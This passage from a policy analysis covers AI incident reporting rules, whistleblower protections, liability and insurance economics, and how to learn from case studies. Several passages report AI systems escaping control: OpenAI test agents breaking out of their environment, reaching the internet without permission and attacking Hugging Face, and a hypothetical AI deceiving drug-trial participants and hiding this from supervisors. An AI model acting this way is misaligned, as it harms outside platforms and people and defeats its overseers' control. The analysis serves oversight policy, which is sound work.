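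Lawyers and policy trackers have differed on whether the postponement covers incident reporting. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the reporting duty as applicable since August 2026 to AI covered by certain product safety laws. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing before the postponement became law, appeared to include incident reporting among the delayed rules. A cautious provider would report anyway, but an authority might struggle to punish one that did not. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that the postponed high-risk requirements will generally apply to systems already on the market only if someone substantially modifies them.

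The July changes also affect who receives the reports. According to Orrick, providers under the AI Office's exclusive supervision will report to that office. These include companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model. A company that builds on someone else's model will usually report to a national authority, even if the model caused the problem.

On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out recommendations to expand incident reporting and have companies develop verified plans for shutting down their models. The recommendations would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These are proposals, so SB 53's definition and deadlines still apply.

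### "Trust but verify"

Like the Illinois Act, SB 53 lets companies decide much of how they manage risk. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, explains this approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in policies that do not work, but if legislators wait until they understand the risks, people may be exposed to serious harm.

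SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence first. Because companies have much of the expertise, the law lets them design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those safeguards. Government bodies are supposed to verify what the companies disclose. Incident reports are part of that evidence. If several developers reported harm after thefts of model weights, for example, legislators could write security rules with more confidence that the rules addressed a real problem.

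This is a sensible way to make policy under uncertainty, but SB 53's definition of an incident suits it poorly. Legislators can learn most from events that are frequent and not too harmful, whereas three of the law's four categories require harm that has already happened, usually death or injury. A year without reports might mean that the models were safe, that companies missed or hid incidents, or that the incidents fell outside the definition. The Carnegie paper itself says California should ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Reports of near misses would serve the law's purpose better, because they could arrive before a disaster.

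The governor's November recommendations rely less on trust, because the state would set baseline standards itself and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

### Practical difficulties

Companies may fear that a report will be used against them in court. The Commission's template for general-purpose models states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. This offers some reassurance, but an injured person's lawyer can still use a report to work out where to find evidence. One solution would be to bar claimants from using the report itself but let them obtain the underlying logs. Companies could then report more candidly, and victims could still get the facts.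 Aviation has gone further with confidential reporting.

The threshold for reporting is also hard to set. A high threshold excludes near misses and small harms that add up, such as thousands of slightly wrong answers about insurance. A low one gives companies more work and may send the authority more reports than it can read. Some researchers nonetheless want reporting to be compulsory for incidents and near misses of any severity. A compromise would require a full report for serious harm and, for near misses, a short standard form that a computer could sort and count. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether one fault that affects 200 clients is one incident or 200.

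Vague wording makes a reporting threshold harder to apply. DLA Piper (2025) reported that industry broadly criticized undefined terms in the EU's definition of a serious incident. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance by 2 August 2025 but published only a draft that September. It had still not published the final version when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared in 2026.

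An incident report may contain trade secrets, or describe a weakness that attackers could exploit before anyone fixes it, so an authority can keep the details confidential and publish general findings. New York's new office, for example, is due to publish annual reports on AI safety from 2028. But an annual report comes too late for a company that will use the same faulty agent next week, so the authority also needs a way to send urgent warnings.

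The logs that investigators need also contain whatever users typed, which may include medical or financial details. Even when names are removed, attackers can sometimes identify people or recover sensitive information. Sidhu and colleagues recommend informed consent or rigorous anonymisation, and collecting as little sensitive data as possible, but they accept that collecting less makes incidents harder to trace. A company could delete most logs after a few weeks and keep only those surrounding an alert, but it would then lose evidence of harms that take months to come to light.

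When several companies share a system, each may expect another to report an incident. Article 73 of the EU AI Act makes the provider responsible for reporting, although the deployer will often find out first. In some cases the 15-day deadline can start when the deployer learns of the incident, possibly before the provider knows about it. The Act also requires deployers to tell the provider immediately, but that rule has been postponed.

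California and New York require the frontier developer to report incidents, but the developer may be several steps away from the harm. Sidhu and colleagues examined the public safety documents of 11 AI developers and found that only Microsoft's and Nvidia's clearly described ways to monitor or trace the use of their AI further down the supply chain. Developers could require customers, by contract, to tell them about incidents. Lawmakers could also require every company involved to report what it knows, with a shared incident number to prevent double counting.

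### Whistleblowers

All these laws rely on companies to report their own incidents. Employees who believe their company has hidden or played down an incident can be a second source of information if they can speak up without losing their jobs. SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act, to the authorities or to suitable people within the company.

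California's whistleblower protection for AI workers covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Jason Winshell reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The limit excludes others who might discover a danger, such as an administrator who notices that someone has deleted an incident's logs.

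California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of the law. It protects them less when they report a dangerous event that involves no violation, which is quite likely in a field with so few rules.

Companies can offer their own channels for staff to raise concerns. Of the 11 developers that Sidhu and colleagues examined, four clearly described such channels, two were vague and five did not mention any. Practice may be better than the public documents suggest. Anthropic, for example, described three channels, one of them anonymous. But an internal channel is of limited use if complaints go to the same managers who decided not to report the incident.

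## Liability and insurance: what economic theory predicts

Audits and incident reports mostly supply information, while liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause. The central prediction of economic theory is that a company that must pay for all the harm it causes will buy any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents. This holds only if the company can pay and its victims can win in court, and both are often doubtful with AI.

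### Three kinds of liability

Suppose the software company's database agent deletes hospital records, and patients who received the wrong treatment as a result sue the company.

Under negligence, the patients must show that the company took less than reasonable care and that this caused their injuries. They usually have to name a precaution that the company should have taken, such as having a person approve every deletion. Doing the same as its competitors does not always protect the company, because US courts ask whether the practice was reasonable. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, can therefore already influence negligence cases.

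Under strict liability, the patients only have to show that the agent caused their injuries. US courts mostly reserve this rule for unusually dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples.

Product liability lies between the two. The patients must show that the agent was defective, which roughly means less safe than people were entitled to expect, but generally not that its maker was careless. In the United States, proving a defect can differ little from proving carelessness, because courts often judge a design by asking whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one.

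A company might take care even without liability if its customers knew how dangerous its product was and would pay less for a riskier one. But hospitals can't easily compare the risks of rival AI agents, and their patients don't choose which one is used.

### A worked example

Suppose a mass deletion of hospital records would cause $500 million of harm and has a 2% chance of happening each year. The software company could pay $2 million a year to have a person approve every deletion, which would cut the chance to 1%. This would prevent an average of $5 million of harm a year (1% of $500 million), so the safeguard is worth the cost.

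Under strict liability, the company reaches the same conclusion by looking only at its own costs. Without the safeguard, it would pay an average of $10 million a year in damages. With the safeguard, it would pay an average of $5 million a year in damages, plus $2 million for the safeguard. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that strict liability makes a company bear the full cost of both precautions and accidents, so the cheapest choice for the company is also the cheapest for society.

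A negligence rule can lead to the same choice. If courts treat the approval step as reasonable care, a company that has it pays no damages, while one that lacks it is liable for the full $10 million.

Negligence and strict liability differ in how much risky activity they allow. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for the remaining 1% risk, which costs patients an average of $5 million a year. If the agent earned $6 million a year before the $2 million cost of the safeguard, the company would make $4 million and keep selling it. Under strict liability, the company would also have to pay the $5 million, so it would withdraw the agent rather than lose $1 million a year. Withdrawal is the better outcome if the $6 million reflects all the good that the agent does.

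Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, studies two reasons why liability may fail to produce enough care. First, the company may be judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it causes. If the software company owns only $100 million, it can't lose more than that, so under strict liability the safeguard saves it just $1 million a year and the company doesn't buy it. Second, victims may not sue or may not win. If they can prove their case only 30% of the time, the safeguard saves just $1.5 million a year, so even a company that could pay in full doesn't buy it.

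| Situation | Yearly saving under strict liability | Buys the $2 million safeguard? | Yearly saving under negligence | Buys it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company can pay and victims always win | $5 million | Yes | $10 million | Yes |
| Company owns only $100 million | $1 million | No | $2 million | Indifferent |
| Victims win 30% of the time | $1.5 million | No | $3 million | Yes |
| Both problems | $0.3 million | No | $0.6 million | No |

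Negligence gives the company a stronger incentive here because buying the safeguard removes all of its liability, whereas under strict liability it removes only half. Under strict liability, the company buys the safeguard only if victims win more than 40% of their cases, while under negligence 20% is enough. But victims have more to prove under negligence. If they would win half their cases under strict liability and only 15% under negligence, the company would buy the safeguard only under strict liability.

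These calculations apply to a company that cares only about average costs. A company that feared ruin or expected to lose customers after an accident might buy the safeguard anyway.

### How higher damages and insurance could help

Courts could raise damages to make up for the cases that victims lose. If victims win 30% of the time, multiplying the original $500 million in damages by 1/0.3, to about $1.67 billion, brings the expected saving back to $5 million. This works only if the company has $1.67 billion to pay. Higher damages have no effect on a company that could not have paid the original $500 million.

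Compulsory insurance can help with companies like that. Suppose the law makes the $100 million company insure for the full $500 million. A fair premium, equal to the average payout, would be $10 million a year without the safeguard and $5 million with it, so the company would spend $2 million on the safeguard to save $5 million in premiums. It probably wouldn't buy full cover by choice. Shavell points out in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000) that most of the premium (here, $8 million of the $10 million) would go towards harm the company could never have paid for itself.

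If the insurer can't tell whether the company has the safeguard, it charges the same premium either way, and a fully insured company has no financial reason to spend the $2 million. Compulsory insurance could then make the company less careful, because without insurance it would risk its own $100 million. Shavell concludes that a ban on liability insurance could sometimes be the better policy.

Insurers can reduce this problem by leaving part of any loss with the company, or by refusing to pay if they find after an accident that a promised safeguard was missing. They can also ask for an audit before they set the premium.

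Insurance does not solve the problem of victims who can't prove their case. If victims win only 30% of the time, the fair premium is $3 million without the safeguard and $1.5 million with it. The safeguard still saves the company only $1.5 million, so the company does not buy it.

### When to prefer regulation

A regulator could order the company to install the approval step. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four considerations for choosing between regulation and liability: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

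Developers understand their models better than regulators do and can choose the cheapest safeguards, which seems to favour liability over regulation for AI. But what developers know depends partly on the law. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A developer that tests for a danger and finds it has created evidence for a future plaintiff. A regulator can require the test, and may also see patterns that no single company can, for instance by comparing incident reports from the whole industry.

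Whether a company can pay depends on the size of the harm. The travel insurer can easily cover a dental bill, and the largest developers could survive a claim for several hundred million dollars. Nobody could pay for a pandemic that terrorists started with a model's help.

People harmed by AI systems often have trouble suing. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) observes that they may struggle to prove, or even recognise, that an AI system caused the harm. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that software made the decision. Small losses are also a barrier, since a thousand customers who each lose $50 to a chatbot's mistake have little reason to hire lawyers.

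Liability costs little to run until someone suffers harm, whereas a regulator has to inspect safe and unsafe companies alike. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives.

Liability therefore looks best suited to harms that are noticeable, traceable and of moderate size, such as the hospital accident. Regulation looks better for harms too large to pay for, or too small and scattered to sue over.

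Lawmakers can also combine regulation with liability. In Shavell's formal model, the regulator can't tell which companies pose the greatest risk, so it sets one minimum standard for all. The threat of liability then leads the riskier companies to do more than the minimum, so the regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability. Liability adds nothing only when companies have so little to lose, or are sued so rarely, that none of them would go beyond the standard.

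### Gabriel Weil's proposal for catastrophic risk

Catastrophes are the hardest harms for liability to deter, but Gabriel Weil, a US law professor, thinks it could deter even these if courts or legislatures changed two rules.

The first is the need to prove negligence. Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that victims of advanced AI will find it extremely difficult to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury. Under current law, they can't argue that the company should not have built or released the system at all. Weil would extend the strict liability rule for abnormally dangerous activities to AI systems whose behaviour their developers can't reliably predict or control.

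The second is the limit on punitive damages, which courts add to compensation. After a large enough catastrophe, the company would be bankrupt or the courts would no longer function. Weil would therefore make companies pay for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug, deceives or pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury decides that releasing a system capable of such deception also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

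The award depends heavily on the jury's estimate. If the jury put the chance at 0.02%, each participant would receive $2 million; at 2%, each would receive $200 million. Weil replies that every policy on catastrophic risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make one because it has seen how the system failed. This is reasonable, but a regulator can often require a sensible precaution without settling whether the risk is 0.02% or 2%.

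In his example, the developer also bears the full $2 billion only if the smaller accident is certain to happen and reach court. If the chance of that were one in ten, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and under Shavell's rule for multiplying damages the award would have to be ten times as large. Weil accepts that his proposal works poorly if such warning accidents are rare. He also accepts that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. To limit this, he would award the extra damages only to the extent that the best ways to prevent the small harm would also reduce the large one.

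Existing US law is a serious obstacle to the proposal. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to set them at a high multiple of the compensation. In the drug trial the multiple would be 200. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, thinks the proposal may violate the constitutional right to due process. Trout also doubts that erratic jury awards would make developers more careful, since developers might consider good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety work.

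### Harm too large for anyone to pay

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a system only if an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer raised enough capital to cover it itself. This gives insurers, who are more cautious than developers, a say in whether a system is released, but no private insurer could pay out $1 trillion.

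Trout proposes that the government take on these risks instead. Developers of large models would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover the losses from a disaster. Risk estimates from a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would determine the fee. Respondents would earn more for "surprisingly common" answers, meaning those more common than the group had predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy for respondents who have no other reason to lie and expect most others to be honest. Developers have another reason to lie, because a lower risk estimate means a lower fee, so Trout would exclude a developer's own answers when calculating that developer's fee.

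The fee resembles a tax on expected harm. A company with $100 million can pay $10 million a year for a 2% annual risk of a $500 million accident, even though it could not pay for the accident itself. But the fee must fall when the company becomes safer. Trout's precedent, the US nuclear programme, based its fees on a plant's maximum power output, so operators could not lower them by running a plant more safely. Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing. Governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either, so in that case the fee could only act as a deterrent.

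### Innovation and shared blame

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give liability a smaller role than Weil does, partly because they worry that strict liability might hinder innovation. Developers receive only some of the benefits of their models, so making them pay for all the harm could stop worthwhile projects. If the hospital agent earned its maker $6 million a year but gave hospitals another $3 million in benefits that they did not pay for, withdrawing it would be a mistake.

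Weil answers that governments should subsidise such benefits directly instead of letting developers impose risks on other people. This is right in principle, but someone would have to identify and value the benefits of a general-purpose model, which is about as hard as estimating its risks.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because courts can take these wider benefits into account. To help victims prove carelessness, he would let a case go to the jury without further evidence of it if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or deliberate wrong. This rule could help the deceived participants in Weil's drug trial without making developers pay for every accident. Ramakrishnan still considers liability inadequate without regulation.

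Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, also objects that strict liability would make the public pay twice for some insurance. Many victims already have health insurance, and companies would buy more insurance against the same injuries and pass the cost on in their prices. The extra safety from strict liability might not be worth that cost.

Responsibility for AI is also often split among several companies. If a developer, an integrator and a deployer each had to pay a third of the $500 million, the one that could install the safeguard would save only $1.67 million a year, less than the safeguard's $2 million cost. The three could agree to share that cost, although large providers tend to dictate the terms of such contracts. A negligence rule can avoid this problem, because if only one company was careless, it pays for all the harm.

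Sometimes nobody can be sure which company or person caused the harm. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the loss. If there is a 40% chance that a company's AI agent deleted a record and a 60% chance that a clerk did, the company pays nothing, however many such cases there are. Some courts have instead made defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm, which in this example would be 40% of the loss. This gives companies roughly the right incentive to prevent harm, provided the court can estimate the odds.

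### What legislators have done

The European Union has moved towards strict liability for some harms. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so people can claim compensation for harm from a defective AI system without proving that its maker was careless. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

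Victims also get help proving their claims. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely. In the worked example, these rules would raise victims' chance of winning above 30%.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. The hospital patients could claim under it, but the hospital could not claim for its own professional records. The travel insurer's customer could not claim for her dental bill either, because her loss is purely financial. A company can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. The defence could matter a good deal for systems that behave in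 ways even their developers did not expect.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made it easier to sue under national negligence rules. Courts could have presumed, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had led to the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

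In the United States, state negligence and product liability law still governs most claims, and politicians have proposed both widening and limiting liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits over AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers published enough information about the tools.

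Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a similar exchange, in which developers certified by a government-authorised private body would be protected from claims over their customers' misuse of the models. This makes sense only if the certifiers get developers to take at least as much care as the lawsuits would have.

California has made only modest changes to liability law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators removed liability provisions from SB 53. Since January 2026, a separate law, AB 316, has barred companies from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously.

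### How insurers have responded

Many business insurance policies used to cover harm from AI because they did not mention it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Fenwick, a law firm, reports that insurers are now stating whether their policies cover AI, and that they exclude it more often than they include it.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which includes any trained system that can create content or responses, and so would apply to the travel insurer's chatbot.

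The insurer Berkley has gone further with what Insurance Journal (2026) describes as an absolute AI exclusion. It applies to several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which pays for clients' losses from poor professional services. It even rules out claims over a company's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. Such an exclusion could leave the travel insurer with no cover for its chatbot's wrong answers.

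In July 2026, it was still unclear how many insurers had adopted the ISO exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected insurers to adopt them quickly, but that some might charge extra to cover AI risks instead, since broad exclusions make a policy less attractive. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, argued that without exclusions insurers might refuse to cover some businesses at all.

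If a company's insurance excludes AI harm, the company has to pay for that harm from its own assets. A rich company may take more care as a result. But if the $100 million company caused the hospital accident, at least $400 million of the victims' losses would go uncompensated. Compulsory insurance would address that shortfall, but if no insurer would sell the cover, the requirement would amount to a ban on the product.

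Some insurers sell policies designed for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered cover for AI systems that underperform. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from chatbots and other AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla assesses the system before insuring it. The AI Underwriting Company combines insurance with its safety standard and audits.

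These insurers are trying to observe the safeguards, as Shavell's theory requires. This is easiest for frequent, small failures, because an insurer can ask a chatbot thousands of questions and count the wrong answers. But to price the hospital policy correctly, an insurer would have to distinguish a 1% yearly risk from a 2% one, possibly without data from any past accidents.

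## What a company case study can and cannot show

Insurers and lawmakers have few statistics on accidents with deployed AI, so they have to learn a lot from detailed accounts of single companies. These accounts can explain how a safeguard failed, but they are a poor guide to how often safeguards fail. The company often has some influence over what they include.

### Five kinds of case study

| Kind | Who controls access | Who controls publication |
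|---|---|---|
| Researcher's field study | The company | The researcher, usually within a confidentiality agreement |
| Official investigation | The investigator, if the law lets it demand records and interviews | The investigator |
| Company post-mortem | The company | The company |
| Court record | The judge, who can order each side to hand over evidence | The court, though the two sides may settle before much becomes public |
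| Showcase of good practice | The company | The company, or an organisation that promotes its work |

A researcher who wants to study a company from the inside, as one team did at the drug company AstraZeneca, needs its permission, but an official investigator may not. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) explains that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aircraft accidents, can visit the site, read all flight logs and maintenance records, and interview staff. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board published more than 19,000 pages of evidence, according to its chair, Homendy (2026).

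OpenAI kept much more control over the inquiry into its own accident. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the platform Hugging Face. OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the three had six days and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the activity had begun weeks earlier. They had no access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents. The public learned more than it would have from the company alone, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for these limits, but it chose both the investigators and the evidence they could examine.

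A company chooses what to showcase, but it usually can't choose the subject of a post-mortem, because outsiders often know about the failure already. Partnership on AI's *Tech Industry Leaders Can Shape Responsible AI Beyond Model Deployment* praises Anthropic for publishing anonymised data on how people use its Claude assistant, and Meta for studying the carbon footprint of its models. Both disclosures are useful, but neither describes a failure. Partnership on AI calls them exceptions and says that knowledge of the harms from deployed AI comes mainly from journalists.

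### What one case can support

Suppose the travel insurer starts using an AI tool to reject invalid claims. Company policy requires a clerk to re-check 200 rejected claims every month. In March, the clerk finds that 30 of the 200 were valid and emails the head of claims, who would have to hire more staff if she switched the tool off. She waits for a software update, which doesn't help. In June, a newspaper interviews several of the customers whose valid claims were rejected, and the insurer switches the tool off and pays them.

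From this one case, a lawmaker can infer that an insurer can know about a serious fault for three months without fixing it, even if this insurer is unusual.

The case also helps explain how the failure happened. The clerk's check worked, but the head of claims received the result and didn't act on it. The emails would be good evidence for this, since they could rule out other explanations, such as that the clerk's message never arrived.

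Finally, the lawmaker can ask whether a rule would have caught the problem. A law requiring monthly checks would have added nothing, because the insurer already did them. A law requiring insurers to switch off any tool that gets more than 5% of sampled rejections wrong would have applied in March, when the tool got 15% wrong. This inference is less certain than the other two, because people might behave differently under the new law. A clerk who knew that a bad result would shut the tool down might have found fewer errors.

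The case can't show how common such failures are. If 1,000 insurers use similar tools, the newspaper could have found this case whether five or 500 of them had ignored a warning. A hundred such stories wouldn't show how common the failures are either, because reporters look for failures. To estimate a rate, someone would have to examine every insurer in a sample chosen without regard to how well their tools had worked.

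Robert Yin, a writer on case-study methods, says that case studies are "generalizable to theoretical propositions and not to populations or universes" (quoted by BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods). In an entry the site also quotes, he says the researcher generalises by first showing how the findings bear on a theory and then using the theory to identify other situations where something similar might happen. The insurer's case fits the theory that a check has little effect when the person who receives the result would lose by acting on it. That theory gives a lawmaker a reason to look at, say, a hospital where the manager who bought an AI system also handles complaints about it, but the lawmaker would still have to find out whether the hospital ignores those complaints.

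Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, argues that one can often generalise from a single well-chosen case. For example, one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. This kind of refutation is of limited help to lawmakers, because few people claim that audits always find faults, and one audit that misses a fault does not refute the claim that audits usually find them.

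Bent Flyvbjerg's idea of a critical case helps show when one company's experience applies to others. A clinic wanted to know whether organic solvents damaged workers' brains, so it picked a workplace that followed all the safety rules. If workers there had brain damage, workers at less careful sites probably did too. Similarly, if a rich company with a large AI governance team can't keep an accurate list of the AI systems it uses, smaller companies probably can't either. But if the rich company succeeds, that is little evidence that smaller ones could. This limit matters when a large company presents its own practice to lawmakers as a model for everyone.

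Critical cases are hard to identify in advance. Flyvbjerg chose Aalborg for a study of urban planning because he thought rational planning was stronger there than anywhere else in Denmark. He reasoned that if it gave way to powerful interests in Aalborg, it would do so everywhere. Halfway through, he realised that the local chamber of industry and commerce was also much stronger than its counterparts elsewhere, so he could no longer draw that conclusion. Anyone choosing an AI company to study has the same problem, and usually knows less about the alternatives than Flyvbjerg knew about Danish cities.

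### Four questions for any case

Cases from different sources are easier to compare using the same four questions: whether a rule applied, whether it produced information, whether anyone with power acted on that information, and whether that action changed the outcome.

A rule applied at the insurer, although only as company policy, and it produced information in March. The head of claims had the power to act on that information but didn't, so the rule changed nothing, and the customers got their money because of the newspaper. A lawmaker who wanted to prevent a repeat should therefore focus less on adding checks than on who receives the results. In May, the insurer could truthfully have published a showcase saying that it re-checked 200 claims a month, but that would have answered only the first question, whether a rule applied.

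The fourth question is hard to answer even when somebody acts, because it means guessing what would have happened otherwise. If the head of claims had switched the tool off in March, and the update had arrived in April and worked, the check would have prevented about a month of wrong rejections.

Firehouse's *NTSB Cites 'Systemic' Flaws in Deadly D.C. Mid-Air Collision* reports that investigators of the Washington collision found thousands of earlier occasions on which airliners and helicopters had come too close near the airport. After a near miss in 2013, a working group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, decided not to.

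### Biases and how to reduce them

Companies prefer to publish what flatters them, so a researcher can insist on settling the terms of publication before starting fieldwork, when nobody knows the result. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a similar proposal from the Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme, for companies that test AI in Utah under relaxed rules. The companies would pledge to publish the findings of any incident investigation. A company that expected bad findings could refuse to sign, so the pledge would work better as a condition of testing under those rules.

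Confidentiality agreements keep details out of case studies, such as error rates, suppliers' names or who dismissed a warning. Readers can't tell whether a detail was left out to protect a trade secret or to protect a manager. An independent person could read the full version and confirm that the published one is fair, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audits. Researchers should also state the limits of their work. Those who examined the OpenAI incident acknowledged that they couldn't review all the material they received. They relied heavily on an OpenAI model to analyse it, and that model had taken part in the activity they were examining.

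Hindsight makes causes look obvious and warnings seem impossible to miss. According to Jackson and Ford, one OpenAI team noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Another team found related evidence on 27 June, and an outage of the message board set off a security response on 5 July. The attack on Hugging Face came on 11 July. To judge whether the staff were careless, one would need to know what each team knew on each date and how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. It would also help to find companies that had the same warnings and no accident.

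Failures that someone catches early often leave no public record. If the head of claims had switched the tool off in March, no newspaper would have written about it. A lawmaker who reads only about disasters sees mostly checks that failed, and could wrongly conclude that checks are useless. Reports of near misses would help, and so would having a researcher read every monthly check from the past year, whatever its result.

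Flyvbjerg disagrees that case studies merely confirm what their writers already believed. He points out that researchers who do them in depth typically report having had to abandon their first ideas. This is a fair defence of researchers who can follow the evidence anywhere, but a weaker defence of post-mortems, whose writers may have a reason to leave out evidence that doesn't fit.

### How aviation gets candid accounts

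US law separates finding the cause of an air accident from deciding who pays for it. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may use any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, explains that the board would otherwise be deciding fault without a full record. Later lawsuits have sometimes uncovered new facts and led to different findings of fault. The rule probably also makes airlines and manufacturers more willing to cooperate, since a jury won't see the board's conclusions.

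A regulation in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations, limits the ban to the report that contains the board's conclusions, including the probable cause. Victims may still use the investigators' factual reports. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which one side argued that it had relied only on factual findings in the board's own report, but the court excluded the report anyway.

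Pilots can report smaller errors in confidence through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. According to AOPA, the FAA introduced it after the investigation of a 1974 airline crash found that people in aviation were not sharing information. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA's *UAS Safety*, a page for drone operators, says that the agency removes personal details, makes dates and places vaguer, and never reveals who sent a report. NASA also bars its analysts from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

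If the FAA learns of the error in some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS* treats the report as evidence of "a constructive attitude". This protection applies only if the error was inadvertent and doesn't show that the pilot is unqualified, and if the pilot reported it within 10 days and had no violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards reports of them to the authorities with the names attached.

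People may not act on good information. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. It says its urgent recommendations after the Washington collision led the Transportation Secretary to act immediately. But in September 2026 it called the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The rules also don't make every company candid. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) warns that blame discourages people from sharing what they know. It praises aviation's safety culture, but also describes how Boeing's culture encouraged irresponsible decisions and unsafe designs.

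### Proposals for an AI investigator

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, was inspired by aviation, but its material comes mainly from the news and trade press, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates aviation accidents, to establish what happened. Providers investigate their own incidents under the EU AI Act, and *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Act does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report the results. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that when companies' AI systems break out of their controls, the companies decide how, when and what to report.

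The OpenAI incident has led to more calls for an investigator. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that experts have called for a new US federal agency. Zaheed Kara's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. California officials had said that the OpenAI incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation.

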